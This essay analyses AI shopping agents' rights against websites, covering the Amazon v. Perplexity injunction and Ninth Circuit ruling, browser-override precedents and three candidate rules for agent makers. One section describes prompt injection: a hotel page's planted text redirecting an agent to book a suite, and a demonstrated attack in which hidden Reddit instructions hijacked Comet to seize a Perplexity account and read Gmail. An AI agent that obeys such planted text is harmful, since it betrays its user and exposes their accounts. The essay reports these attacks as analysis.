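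Perplexity called Amazon a bully that cared more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easier. The accusation has some merit, because an agent can skip the products that sellers have paid Amazon to put at the top of the page. But Amazon's commercial motive doesn't determine who is visiting its site.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, after indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney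 gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to intervene, and that court put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Power Ventures and the borrowed key

Chesney had followed the Ninth Circuit's own 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users', because Facebook stored the data on its servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before.

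Amazon argued that Perplexity was in Power's position because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Perplexity compared Comet to Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone considering Apple the buyer. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously, whereas an ordinary browser passively displays pages. Amazon had a point, because autofill enters details the customer has already supplied, while the Assistant may choose one pack of batteries out of dozens. But people often let someone else choose what to buy for them, and they are still the ones making the purchase.

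Briefs supporting Perplexity include EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's theory would also apply to screen readers, pop-up blockers and tools that restyle pages.

This warning goes too far as a reply to Amazon's argument about servers, because when a screen reader runs entirely on the user's computer, its maker does not control what it does there. The warning would apply to assistive software that sends a picture of the page to a server and acts on the response. It is also a good reply to Amazon's demand that customers' software obey its terms. Rescorla points out that a site could use the same reasoning to forbid ad blockers and then sue the maker of a browser that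 has one built in.

Publishers answered that users cannot pass on access that a site has refused. Power Ventures supports this argument, and so does everyday experience, since a club that admits a member does not have to admit the member's assistant. But the argument assumes that the user has passed access to someone else, which Perplexity denied. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, and that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

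The law might allow an AI agent to log in with a password that a customer has given it. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post on Reason's website, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) proposes that someone who borrows a password is authorised only while acting for the account's owner. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account to collect students' assignments, and considers that the assistant was legally Kerr for that purpose. By contrast, a court found that an employee given a house key to feed the owner's pets was trespassing when he used it to enter for another reason.

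Kerr also asks whether a shopping account is private in the sense the CFAA requires, since many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of customers. Amazon's accounts hold addresses, payment details and past orders, so at least some of the pages behind the login are private. The argument that accounts aren't private would be stronger for a shop that asks people to register only so it can send them offers.

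### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Judge Smith started from the CFAA's word "whoever", which covers people and companies. The Assistant is neither, so it can't be the one accessing Amazon. This didn't rule out a claim against Perplexity, which is a company and might have been using the Assistant to access Amazon.

The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one, so Smith asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity had received screenshots from customers' computers and sent instructions back to them. Neither involved entering Amazon's servers, so the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

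Smith gave two further reasons for caution. The CFAA is a criminal law, so courts resolve genuine ambiguities in it against liability. And if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who had asked it to buy something might be guilty of helping, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution.

The ruling is a reasonable reading of a law against hacking, but while it establishes who entered the site, it is much less useful for deciding who was in charge of the visit. Someone who guides a visitor around a warehouse by phone has not entered the warehouse, even if they decide everything the visitor does there.

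The reasoning is less developed on California's computer crime law, which also forbids causing a computer to be accessed and counts causing input to a computer as access. A company whose servers choose every click could well be causing input to Amazon's computers without entering them. Smith accepted that the Californian definition might be broader but held that the customer was still the person accessing Amazon.

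Smith left Power Ventures in place. The judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and mostly considered whether it had permission. Smith wrote that the two cases differed "in several respects" but described only this difference. A company that logs in to a site from its own servers after the site has told it to stop is therefore still likely to face legal trouble.

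The precedent Perplexity favoured, a case about BrandTotal, didn't match this one either. BrandTotal's browser extension copied what Facebook sent to users as they browsed. A lower court had found that this was not access to Facebook's computers, but Smith noted that the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

Smith also stated limits to the decision. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the Assistant does, or what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that took it into Amazon's servers. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users.

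### The customer's share of the blame

That footnote could be bad for customers, because if they are the ones visiting Amazon, they are also the ones breaking its rules. IAPP notes that Amazon's conditions on AI agents are addressed to users who deploy an agent, not to companies such as Perplexity. In comments added to McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves, perhaps even under the CFAA.

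Amazon can also close the accounts of customers who use Perplexity's Assistant. The lawyer Zefang Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had closed any for that reason. Amazon may prefer to sue Perplexity because it can do that without losing paying customers, which would fit IAPP's report of suspensions that Amazon later reversed.

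In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, and Amazon can prove it, the August ruling may not stand, because it depends on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

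The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' logins. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so it doesn't rely entirely on agents identifying themselves.

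Amazon compared Muse, as it had Comet, to a food delivery app, which it said doesn't take orders for a restaurant that refuses to take part. But Comet's users buy from Amazon in their own names, through accounts they already have. The comparison would be closer if Perplexity ran its own shop and passed orders on to Amazon. Amazon itself offers a feature, "Buy for Me", that buys from other retailers' sites on behalf of Amazon's customers.

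### Moving the model and misusing the login

The ruling depends on which computer contacts the shop, so one way to test it is to change the arrangement and see whether the answer should change too. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer imagined someone cutting the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer. He argued that "everything stops" in that case, so the customer can't be the only one accessing Amazon.

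The Assistant would stop working without Perplexity's servers, but the purchase would also fail if the customer never asked for it. The court accepted that the Assistant relies on those servers but did not treat Perplexity as the visitor. The dependence matters more ethically, because Perplexity could stop the Assistant from shopping on Amazon at any time, and Amazon has asked it to. Perplexity therefore shares responsibility for letting the purchases continue.

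Rescorla answered the lawyer by suggesting that Perplexity could include a smaller, less capable model in Comet and run it on the customer's computer. Cutting the connection would then change nothing. Under the August ruling, Amazon's claim against Perplexity would be weaker still, and customers would no longer have to send screenshots of their accounts to anyone. But Amazon would receive the same clicks from the same computer, and Rescorla doubts that it would be any happier. Perplexity would also keep much of its influence, because it could still change the model and its instructions through software updates.

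Other companies have moved towards running agents on their own machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Wu notes, works on its own virtual computer. If a customer has it log in to a shop and buy the batteries, OpenAI's machines contact the shop directly, much as the Ninth Circuit implied that Power's had contacted Facebook. A court might then decide that OpenAI was the visitor, even though the customer had asked for the same thing. This gives companies a legal reason to run agents on their customers' computers, whether or not that is safest.

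In Rescorla's most troubling variant, the browser's maker acts without any request from the user. Browsers like Comet carry out commands from a server, so the maker could use its customers' browsers at night to collect prices from Amazon. The traffic would come from the customers' computers and use their logins, just as it does when they ask the browser to buy batteries. Rescorla, who doesn't accuse Perplexity of doing this, thinks most technologists would say that the maker was the one visiting the site.

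The Ninth Circuit left room for a court to agree. Under Kerr's test, the maker would be like the employee who came back with the house key. It also couldn't ethically claim a browser's freedom to override a site's requests, since no user wanted the visit, and it would be betraying the customers whose logins it used.

| Arrangement | What contacts the shop | Who wanted the visit | Is the maker accessing the shop under the CFAA? | Can the maker say it acts for the user? |
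|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, as the court described it | Customer's computer | Customer | Probably not | Yes |
| The model runs on the customer's computer | Customer's computer | Customer | Even less likely | Yes |
| The agent runs on the maker's servers | Maker's computer | Customer | Undecided, but Power Ventures is a risk | Yes |
| The maker sends its own requests | Customer's computer | Maker | Undecided, but more likely | No |

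The last two columns differ because the legal answer has so far depended on the agent's technical setup, while the ethical claim depends on whose task the agent is doing. Wu wants the legal answer to depend on the task too. Courts would presume that an agent following its user's instructions has the user's permission to be on the site, wherever the agent runs. A site could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent's maker had used a particular visit for its own purposes.

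This would treat a customer who buys batteries through ChatGPT the same as one who uses Comet, but it would be harder to apply because the shop never sees what the customer asked for. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest during a lawsuit. That may be practical for Amazon, but a small shop is unlikely to sue just to find out what a customer asked for.

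### Tasks that change along the way

A single visit can also serve two purposes. Rescorla mentions the possibility that Perplexity trains its models on the pages Comet retrieves for users. If it did, the user would have wanted the visit but not necessarily the training. Perplexity could justify reading the page by pointing to the user's request, but it would have no better excuse than any training crawler for ignoring the site's wishes about how the copy is used.

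An agent can also end up working for someone other than its user. AI models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text on the pages they read, so an attacker can redirect an agent by putting instructions in a page. This is called prompt injection. Rescorla imagines a traveller who asks for the cheapest hotel room. The hotel's page includes the sentence "I've changed my mind about the cheapest room", followed by a request for a big suite, and the agent books the suite. The Brave browser's makers demonstrated a more serious attack on Comet. A user asked it to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail.

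Under Wu's presumption, the agent that booked the suite would, oddly, still count as acting for the traveller, because only the maker's own purposes can defeat the presumption. That is fair to the maker under hacking law, since an agent fooled by a hotel's site hasn't hacked it. But the traveller asked for the cheapest room, so the maker can't justify the booking by saying the traveller wanted it.

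## Whether the browser precedents carry over to AI agents

An agent that books the cheapest room, as the traveller asked, is easier to defend than one that books a suite. Its maker can point out that browsers have overridden websites' preferences for their users' benefit for decades, and say that the agent is doing the same. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A site's developers can't foresee the needs of everyone who uses it.
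2. A user agent may therefore override a site's declared preference for its user's sake.
3. An AI agent that follows a user's instruction is a user agent.
4. So an AI agent may override a site's declared preferences for its user's sake.

W3C's architecture group has not settled whether the browser precedents carry over to AI agents. At a meeting in London, it discussed whether the web's principles should adapt to AI systems or AI systems should adapt to "existing web norms", according to a W3C post that API Evangelist republished.

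The second step is ambiguous. Browsers override `autocomplete="off"` on login forms but enforce HSTS even when the user wants to bypass it, so the precedents show only that a user agent may sometimes override a site. They therefore support only the conclusion that an AI agent may sometimes do so too, which few people would dispute. A stronger conclusion requires knowing what made the browsers' overrides acceptable and whether it is also true of agents.

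### What sites can't foresee

Browser makers have long held the first premise. A Mozilla text that Eric Rescorla quotes on Educated Guesswork says that people's needs are diverse and that relying on site owners to anticipate them "is often inadequate". Someone who struggles to read a site's typeface, for example, can change it without asking the site's owner.

Declarations also go out of date. In IETF's *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a mailing list contributor complained that technical staff often add a robots.txt rule for a temporary problem and never remove it. The contributor had talked repeatedly with a deputy librarian of Congress about a rule blocking robots from public domain material. Badii adds that a large platform may hold work by millions of people, so its owner's setting applies to creators who never chose it.

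But many preferences have nothing to do with users' needs. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 American publishers, told the Ninth Circuit that its members must be able to distinguish people from bots. Subscriptions, advertising and affiliate links, which pay a publisher when a reader follows one and buys something, all depend on human readers. A newspaper that turns AI agents away may do so because it knows its readers would like a free summary.

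A reader's need is just as real when a site has some reason for its preference other than ignorance of users' needs, but the argument from precedent is weaker in that case. Such ignorance is a good reason to override a designer who chose a text size that some people can't read, but it doesn't justify overriding a publisher who understands what readers want and doesn't wish to provide it on those terms.

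### Two accounts of the browser's bargain

Mark Nottingham, who wrote RFC 8890, and Rescorla both think browsers should represent their users. They also both describe the relationship between browsers and sites as a bargain, but they disagree about its terms.

In Rescorla's version, site owners can offer an elaborate service that anyone can use without installing anything and that no app store can reject. In exchange, they accept that users decide how to view the site and which software to view it with. Rescorla therefore regards agentic browsing as "just another browser feature". A customer who downloads Comet and opens Amazon with it has deliberately chosen Comet's way of shopping over Amazon's.

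An agent can also give customers a different way to shop, which Amazon has refused to provide. Amazon offers affiliates a programming interface to its catalogue, but its terms forbid them to build an app that imitates Amazon's own shopping app. An agent doesn't need Amazon's cooperation, because it can read the site's ordinary pages and click their buttons.

Nottingham, in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026), says a browser balances its user's interests against those of the sites, so it is "an agent for them too". For instance, users want accessibility tools, while sites want their pages to look as designed. Browser makers and others negotiate these compromises openly in bodies such as W3C and the IETF, and people who dislike the result can switch browsers. Nottingham thinks it matters that everyone gets the same deal, because individuals who had to negotiate with every site would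 give up from exhaustion, as they do with cookie banners.

In Nottingham's view, AI agents have no such settled role. No public standard defines what an agent does and doesn't do, so neither its user nor the sites it visits know what to expect. A publisher knows roughly what Firefox will do with an article, but an agent might use it once and discard it, store it, or republish it.

This account oversimplifies the history a little. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped obeying `autocomplete="off"` for passwords without any formal agreement, and Apple decided on its own to let users zoom on pages that had disabled it. No standard required Safari to leave out lists without bullets. Rescorla's account fits these cases better, because the browser makers did what they thought their users wanted and left sites to adapt.

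Nottingham's argument about expectations is stronger. Each of those overrides was narrow, and web developers could learn about it and plan for it. A bank that tested its login page in Chrome 34 could see that the browser would offer to save the password. It would learn much less from testing an AI agent once, because the agent may do something different on the next visit or for the next customer.

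### Promises a user has made

W3C's remark about credible commitments gives sites some protection even under a strict duty of loyalty. In W3C's August wording, once a user has accepted such a restriction, "it's not disloyal to maintain that commitment after getting the services". The timing matters because a user who already has the article or film loses nothing by breaking the promise, and a sensible site owner will expect them to break it. If every browser released its user at that point, sites would stop making offers that depend on such promises, and users who would gladly have kept their word would lose out too.

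The remark was already in the first draft of November 2025. How it applies to agents depends on what counts as a commitment. A customer who accepts a limit of two per person to get a sale price has made a commitment, because they knew the condition and got something in return. A person whose agent fetches a page despite robots.txt has promised nothing and has probably never heard of the file.

Advertising is a harder case. Notes from a W3C discussion of AI agents (W3C, 2025) record the point that sites earn money from content "based on the assumption that ads will be seen by users". Users haven't promised to look at ads just because sites assume they will. But if a site offered a free article to anyone who watched a 30-second ad, and an agent accepted the offer and then skipped the ad, it would be breaking its user's promise.

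Agents also create a problem that browsers mostly avoided. An agent can click "I agree" itself, so the user might be bound by conditions they have never seen. An agent should tell its user about a restriction before relying on W3C's remark to hold them to it. The remark is only a permission, and doesn't oblige a user agent to accept whatever commitment a site asks for.

### Whether an AI agent is a user agent

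W3C's definition covers AI systems that act on a user's behalf, so the third premise is true if one accepts the definition. Apple's Safari team goes further. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes a statement by Mike Wyrzykowski of that team, who wrote that an agent acting for a user "is, in effect, assistive technology", so a site should let it operate the page as the user would and "not single it out for different treatment".

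If this is right, the strongest precedents, those for disabled people, apply to agents too. It is right about some agents, such as one that fills in forms for a person who can't use a keyboard. But browsers let assistive software override sites because some people couldn't otherwise use those sites, and most people who send an agent to buy batteries could buy them without help. In W3C's *Incubation* (2026), the minutes of its WebMCP review, one participant complained that developers were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes, although assistive technology "is for people". A screen reader might then read that text aloud to someone who has no use for it.

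Agents are also less predictable than the software in the precedents. At the same review, Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, said that a sloppy agent could type a social security number into a pizza site. Browsers also put data in the wrong boxes, but they follow fixed patterns that developers can often work out and avoid, as one did by renaming a "city" field "dragonDen". Such patterns are much harder to find in a model that may interpret the same page differently on another day.

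Rescorla accepts that AI models misread instructions and that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. But all browsers have security flaws, and he thinks an attacker who controls an agent can do no more harm on Amazon than one who exploits a serious flaw in an ordinary browser. He adds that such flaws are valuable to attackers, so few would use one just to buy themselves an iPad, whereas prompt injection might become cheap enough for that. The comparison shows that a vulnerable agent can still be a user agent. It also suggests that Amazon has some reason to worry about fraud, even if its main aim is to protect its advertising.

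The objection about loyalty is more serious. Nottingham argues that people think of an agent as "theirs" even though they have little assurance that it works for them. He lists many products that served their makers at their owners' expense, such as Microsoft's new Outlook program, which sent the passwords for other companies' email servers to Microsoft's cloud. News/Media Alliance similarly accuses AI companies of repeatedly stockpiling information from their users. It cites a news report about Anthropic's coding tool and a general page of privacy advice, which is thin evidence for a charge against a whole industry.

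A disloyal agent is still a user agent by W3C's definition, just as a browser that sells its users' history is still a browser. Nottingham's examples therefore don't refute the third premise, but they do show that it justifies less than an agent's maker might hope. In W3C's text, being a user agent brings duties of protection, honesty and loyalty, and the freedom to override a site makes sense only as a way of carrying out those duties. A maker that steers customers towards products that earn it a commission can't cite loyalty to the customer to justify ignoring the shop's wishes.

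Nottingham thinks agents could gain a proper role if public standards limited which tools they can use and what permissions they can ask for. Confining each agent to a secure part of the computer wouldn't be enough, because every agent could still keep asking its user for more access until the user gave in. He concedes that an early standard could easily get the balance wrong, since people are still finding out what AI is good for. He expects agents to do well inside companies without any such standard, because contracts already govern how a company and its suppliers behave.

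### Scale and lost income

Even a loyal, competent agent may burden a site more than a browser does. Most of the browser overrides changed what happened on the user's own computer. When someone enlarges the text on a page, for example, the site's server sends the same data it would have sent otherwise. An agent can send the server far more requests than a person would, and it can take away the attention the site relies on for revenue.

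Marro and colleagues observe that harm from automation "often emerges from scale rather than intent". One automated form submission may be harmless, while hundreds per second could overwhelm a server. A website could therefore use their agent-permissions.json file to tell agents to press a "Post" button no more than ten times an hour, or to get a person's confirmation before following a link. Browsers never needed such rules for ordinary users, who can only click and type so fast.

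Publishers have figures showing that they are already losing readers to AI, but most of the figures are about uses of AI other than agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, cites Cloudflare data in which OpenAI fetched 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and Anthropic 73,000. Those ratios describe crawlers, which have no user waiting for the page. Srinivasan also cites a Pew study in which people clicked on a search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. That substantial loss comes from search pages, not from agents that customers have sent to a site.

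One of Srinivasan's examples is Tailwind CSS, a popular set of tools for styling websites. AI coding assistants write Tailwind code, so programmers have less reason to read its documentation, where they used to discover the company's paid products. Visits to the documentation fell by 40% from early 2023 and revenue fell by 80%, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind. In January 2026 the company laid off three-quarters of its engineers. An assistant that has already learned Tailwind can reduce programmers' need for the documentation without visiting the site itself, so a rule about how agents treat a site's preferences wouldn't have prevented these losses.

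The obvious precedent for lost advertising is ad blocking. Rescorla warns that sites could use Amazon's reasoning against ad blockers, which is a good reason to be wary of that reasoning. But ad blocking is a weak precedent for agents' makers, because the German courts still haven't decided whether it infringes copyright. Ad blocking also takes less from a publisher, because a reader with an ad blocker still visits the site, where the publisher can ask them to subscribe, while an agent's user may never see the site.

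Srinivasan calls what the site loses "experiential control", the power to decide what visitors see and in what order. Sites have never fully had this power, since any visitor could install a different browser or restyle the page. But few visitors did, and many businesses were built on the assumption that few would. The objection that sites will lose income is therefore best understood as an objection to how many people will use agents. It doesn't show that any one of those people is doing something a browser user isn't entitled to do.

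### Three rules for an agent's maker

A company that builds agents could adopt one of three rules. Under a *compliance rule*, its agent follows every preference a site declares. Under a *legal rule*, the agent follows only access controls and the law. Under a *harm rule*, the agent decides whether to override a preference based on what kind of preference it is and whom the override would harm.

Marro and colleagues favour something close to the compliance rule. They want the standard software for building agents to check a site's permissions automatically, so that anyone who wants to ignore them has to switch the check off. They expect some people who run their own agents to switch it off, but think that large companies mostly won't, because sites would block their agents and the companies' reputations would suffer. Lightpanda, which makes a browser for AI agents and scrapers, added support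 for robots.txt because it wants machine traffic to become "a better citizen of the web". It also tells its customers that they are responsible for how they use the browser.

News/Media Alliance wants a stricter rule for pages behind a login or paywall. A user could send an agent there only if the site had an agreement with the agent's maker. That would let a site veto software its paying subscribers use, and no browser maker has accepted such a veto as a general rule.

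The compliance rule is easy to follow and lets sites know what to expect. But if browsers had adopted it, banks could still disable password managers and readers on iPhones couldn't enlarge many pages. The rule also carries a security risk, because a malicious site could put instructions in its permissions file to manipulate the agent. Marro and colleagues therefore advise treating the file as untrusted, and an agent that does so can't promise to do everything in it.

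Badii's now-expired IETF draft supports the legal rule, proposing that people should be able to use ordinary tools for lawful activities "regardless of preferences to the contrary". Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* makes the related argument that security laws shouldn't undermine how people want to use the internet. American hacking law already resembles the legal rule in one respect. According to Srinivasan, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that liability depends on whether someone entered a system that was closed to them, not on whether they broke a written policy once inside.

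The problem with the legal rule is that if polite requests have no effect, site owners who care about their preferences have to build gates. Srinivasan expects more paywalls and compulsory logins unless sites can tell honest agents from dishonest ones, and she proposes that agents prove who runs them. The operator would sign each request with a secret key, and the site would check the signature against a public key, so a scraper could no longer pose as someone else's agent. But she also warns that a few identity providers could end up deciding who may use the web. Gates are a particular problem for small sites, which may not be able to afford good ones, and for disabled visitors, whose tools a crude gate may block.

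The cost rule is closest to what browser makers have done, and AIPREF's current draft permits it because whoever receives a preference can choose whether to follow it. Its weakness is that the agent's maker does the judging, and the maker wants to please its customers, who are often not the people a mistake would harm. TollBit (2026) says the argument that agents may ignore robots.txt because browsers ignore it seems reasonable to AI companies but should make publishers uncomfortable. TollBit sells services to publishers, but the companies making the argument have just as much at stake.

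### The rules applied to five cases

The compliance and legal rules differ most on the blind reader and the identity number. The cost rule mostly matches the legal rule when an override affects only the user, and the compliance rule when it would burden other people.

| Case | Compliance rule | Legal rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind user wants a page read aloud that disallows AI use | Refuse | Read it | Read it |
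| An agent is about to enter an identity number in a field marked "off" | Leave the field to the user | Fill it in | Ask the user first |
| An agent skips sponsored results | Allowed, unless the site has declared otherwise | Allowed, unless a binding term forbids it | Allowed |
| An agent is about to exceed a per-customer purchase limit | Stop | Stop if the checkout or a contract enforces the limit | Stop |
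| An agent needs thousands of pages for one question | Stop at any declared limit | Continue until the site blocks it | Fetch fewer pages, or fetch them slowly |

Suppose a blind user's software finds an illustrated recipe and needs a generative model to describe the photographs. Under the compliance rule, the software would refuse to read the page. An ordinary screen reader needs no generative model, so it could still read the text, but the user would miss the photographs. Badii uses a similar example, a tool that describes websites to visually impaired people, to show what a broad restriction could prevent.

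The agent burdens the site only as much as one visitor reading one page, so the compliance rule is hard to defend here. PDF 2.0 is an unusually close precedent because it took the same choice away from publishers. But this reasoning does not justify training a model on the recipe.

A tenant asks an agent to complete a rental application in which the social security number field has `autocomplete="off"`. Under the compliance rule, the tenant types the number. This is a small nuisance for most people, but avoiding typing may be why someone with a motor impairment wanted an agent. Under the legal rule, the agent enters the number, because the attribute neither blocks access nor has the force of law. Under the cost rule, the tenant should decide, because they bear most of the risk. Chrome similarly asks for confirmation before it fills in a passport number.

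Farolino's sloppy agent could give a pizza site its user's social security number whether it ignored the attribute or followed every declaration on the page. The site has no field for social security numbers, so the agent would be typing the number into a box meant for something else, such as delivery instructions, which the site has no reason to mark "off". Only the agent's maker can prevent this, by taking care to protect its own user.

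A customer asks an agent for the best-value batteries, and the agent skips the sponsored ones. The compliance rule barely applies here, because the label "sponsored" describes a product and isn't a request to look at it. But a shop could add a request to its permissions file that agents consider sponsored products, and an agent following the rule would then have to spend its user's time on advertisements.

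Under the cost rule, it is acceptable for an agent to skip sponsored products, because a human customer may scroll past them too and the shop still makes a sale. Making agents look at them might not help the sellers. News/Media Alliance complains that bots distort the counts of views and clicks on which advertising markets depend, and an agent that opened every sponsored product would distort those counts. It would not be acceptable for the agent's maker to replace the shop's sponsored products with its own, because the maker would take the shop's advertising income and leave the customer no better off.

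Suppose a shop limits each customer to two games consoles at a reduced price, and someone tells an agent to buy six. If the shop's checkout enforces the limit, the agent would have to open extra accounts under false names, which all three rules forbid. If the limit is in terms that bind the customer, the legal rule also requires the agent to respect it. If the limit is only a notice on the page, the rules differ, and an agent following the legal rule could place three orders of two consoles each.

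Under the cost rule, the agent should stop at two, because buying more would leave fewer consoles for other customers. They are users too, and RFC 8890 advises minimising harm when users' interests conflict. The buyer has also accepted a condition in return for a lower price, which is the kind of commitment W3C had in mind. None of the browser precedents supports an override here. When a browser saves a password despite "off", it doesn't reduce what other customers can buy.

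A user asks which of a shop's products have become cheaper this year, and the agent sets out to open all of the shop's thousands of product pages. Under the compliance rule, the agent stops at any limit the shop has declared. It can carry on if there is no declared limit, so the rule protects only sites whose owners anticipated the problem. Under the legal rule, the agent continues until the shop blocks it, by which time the site may be slow for everyone else.

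Unlike the other two rules, the cost rule depends on details such as how many pages the agent fetches from each site and how quickly. Fetching one page from each of five thousand sites puts almost no load on any of them, but fetching five thousand pages from one small shop in a minute could be a serious burden. The agent could instead fetch the pages overnight, use a price list if the shop publishes one, or ask the user to choose a category. Badii objects to limits that would make individuals depend on the big AI companies to automate large tasks. Slowing the agent down meets that objection better than refusing the task.

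The comparison with browsers is also least convincing in this case. The user did ask the question, but a person with a browser would have given up after a few dozen pages. Sites that left their pages open to browsers were relying on this limit, whether or not they said so.

Sites could accept the cost rule more easily if agent makers published in advance how they would handle cases like these. A shop could then check how many pages an agent will open in an hour, and a publisher could check what happens to an article after the agent has read it aloud. A company could still change its policy at any time, as OpenAI did when it revised what it said about ChatGPT-User and robots.txt. Nottingham's remedy, standards that several companies negotiate in public, would be slower, but it would make it much harder for one company to make such a change alone.
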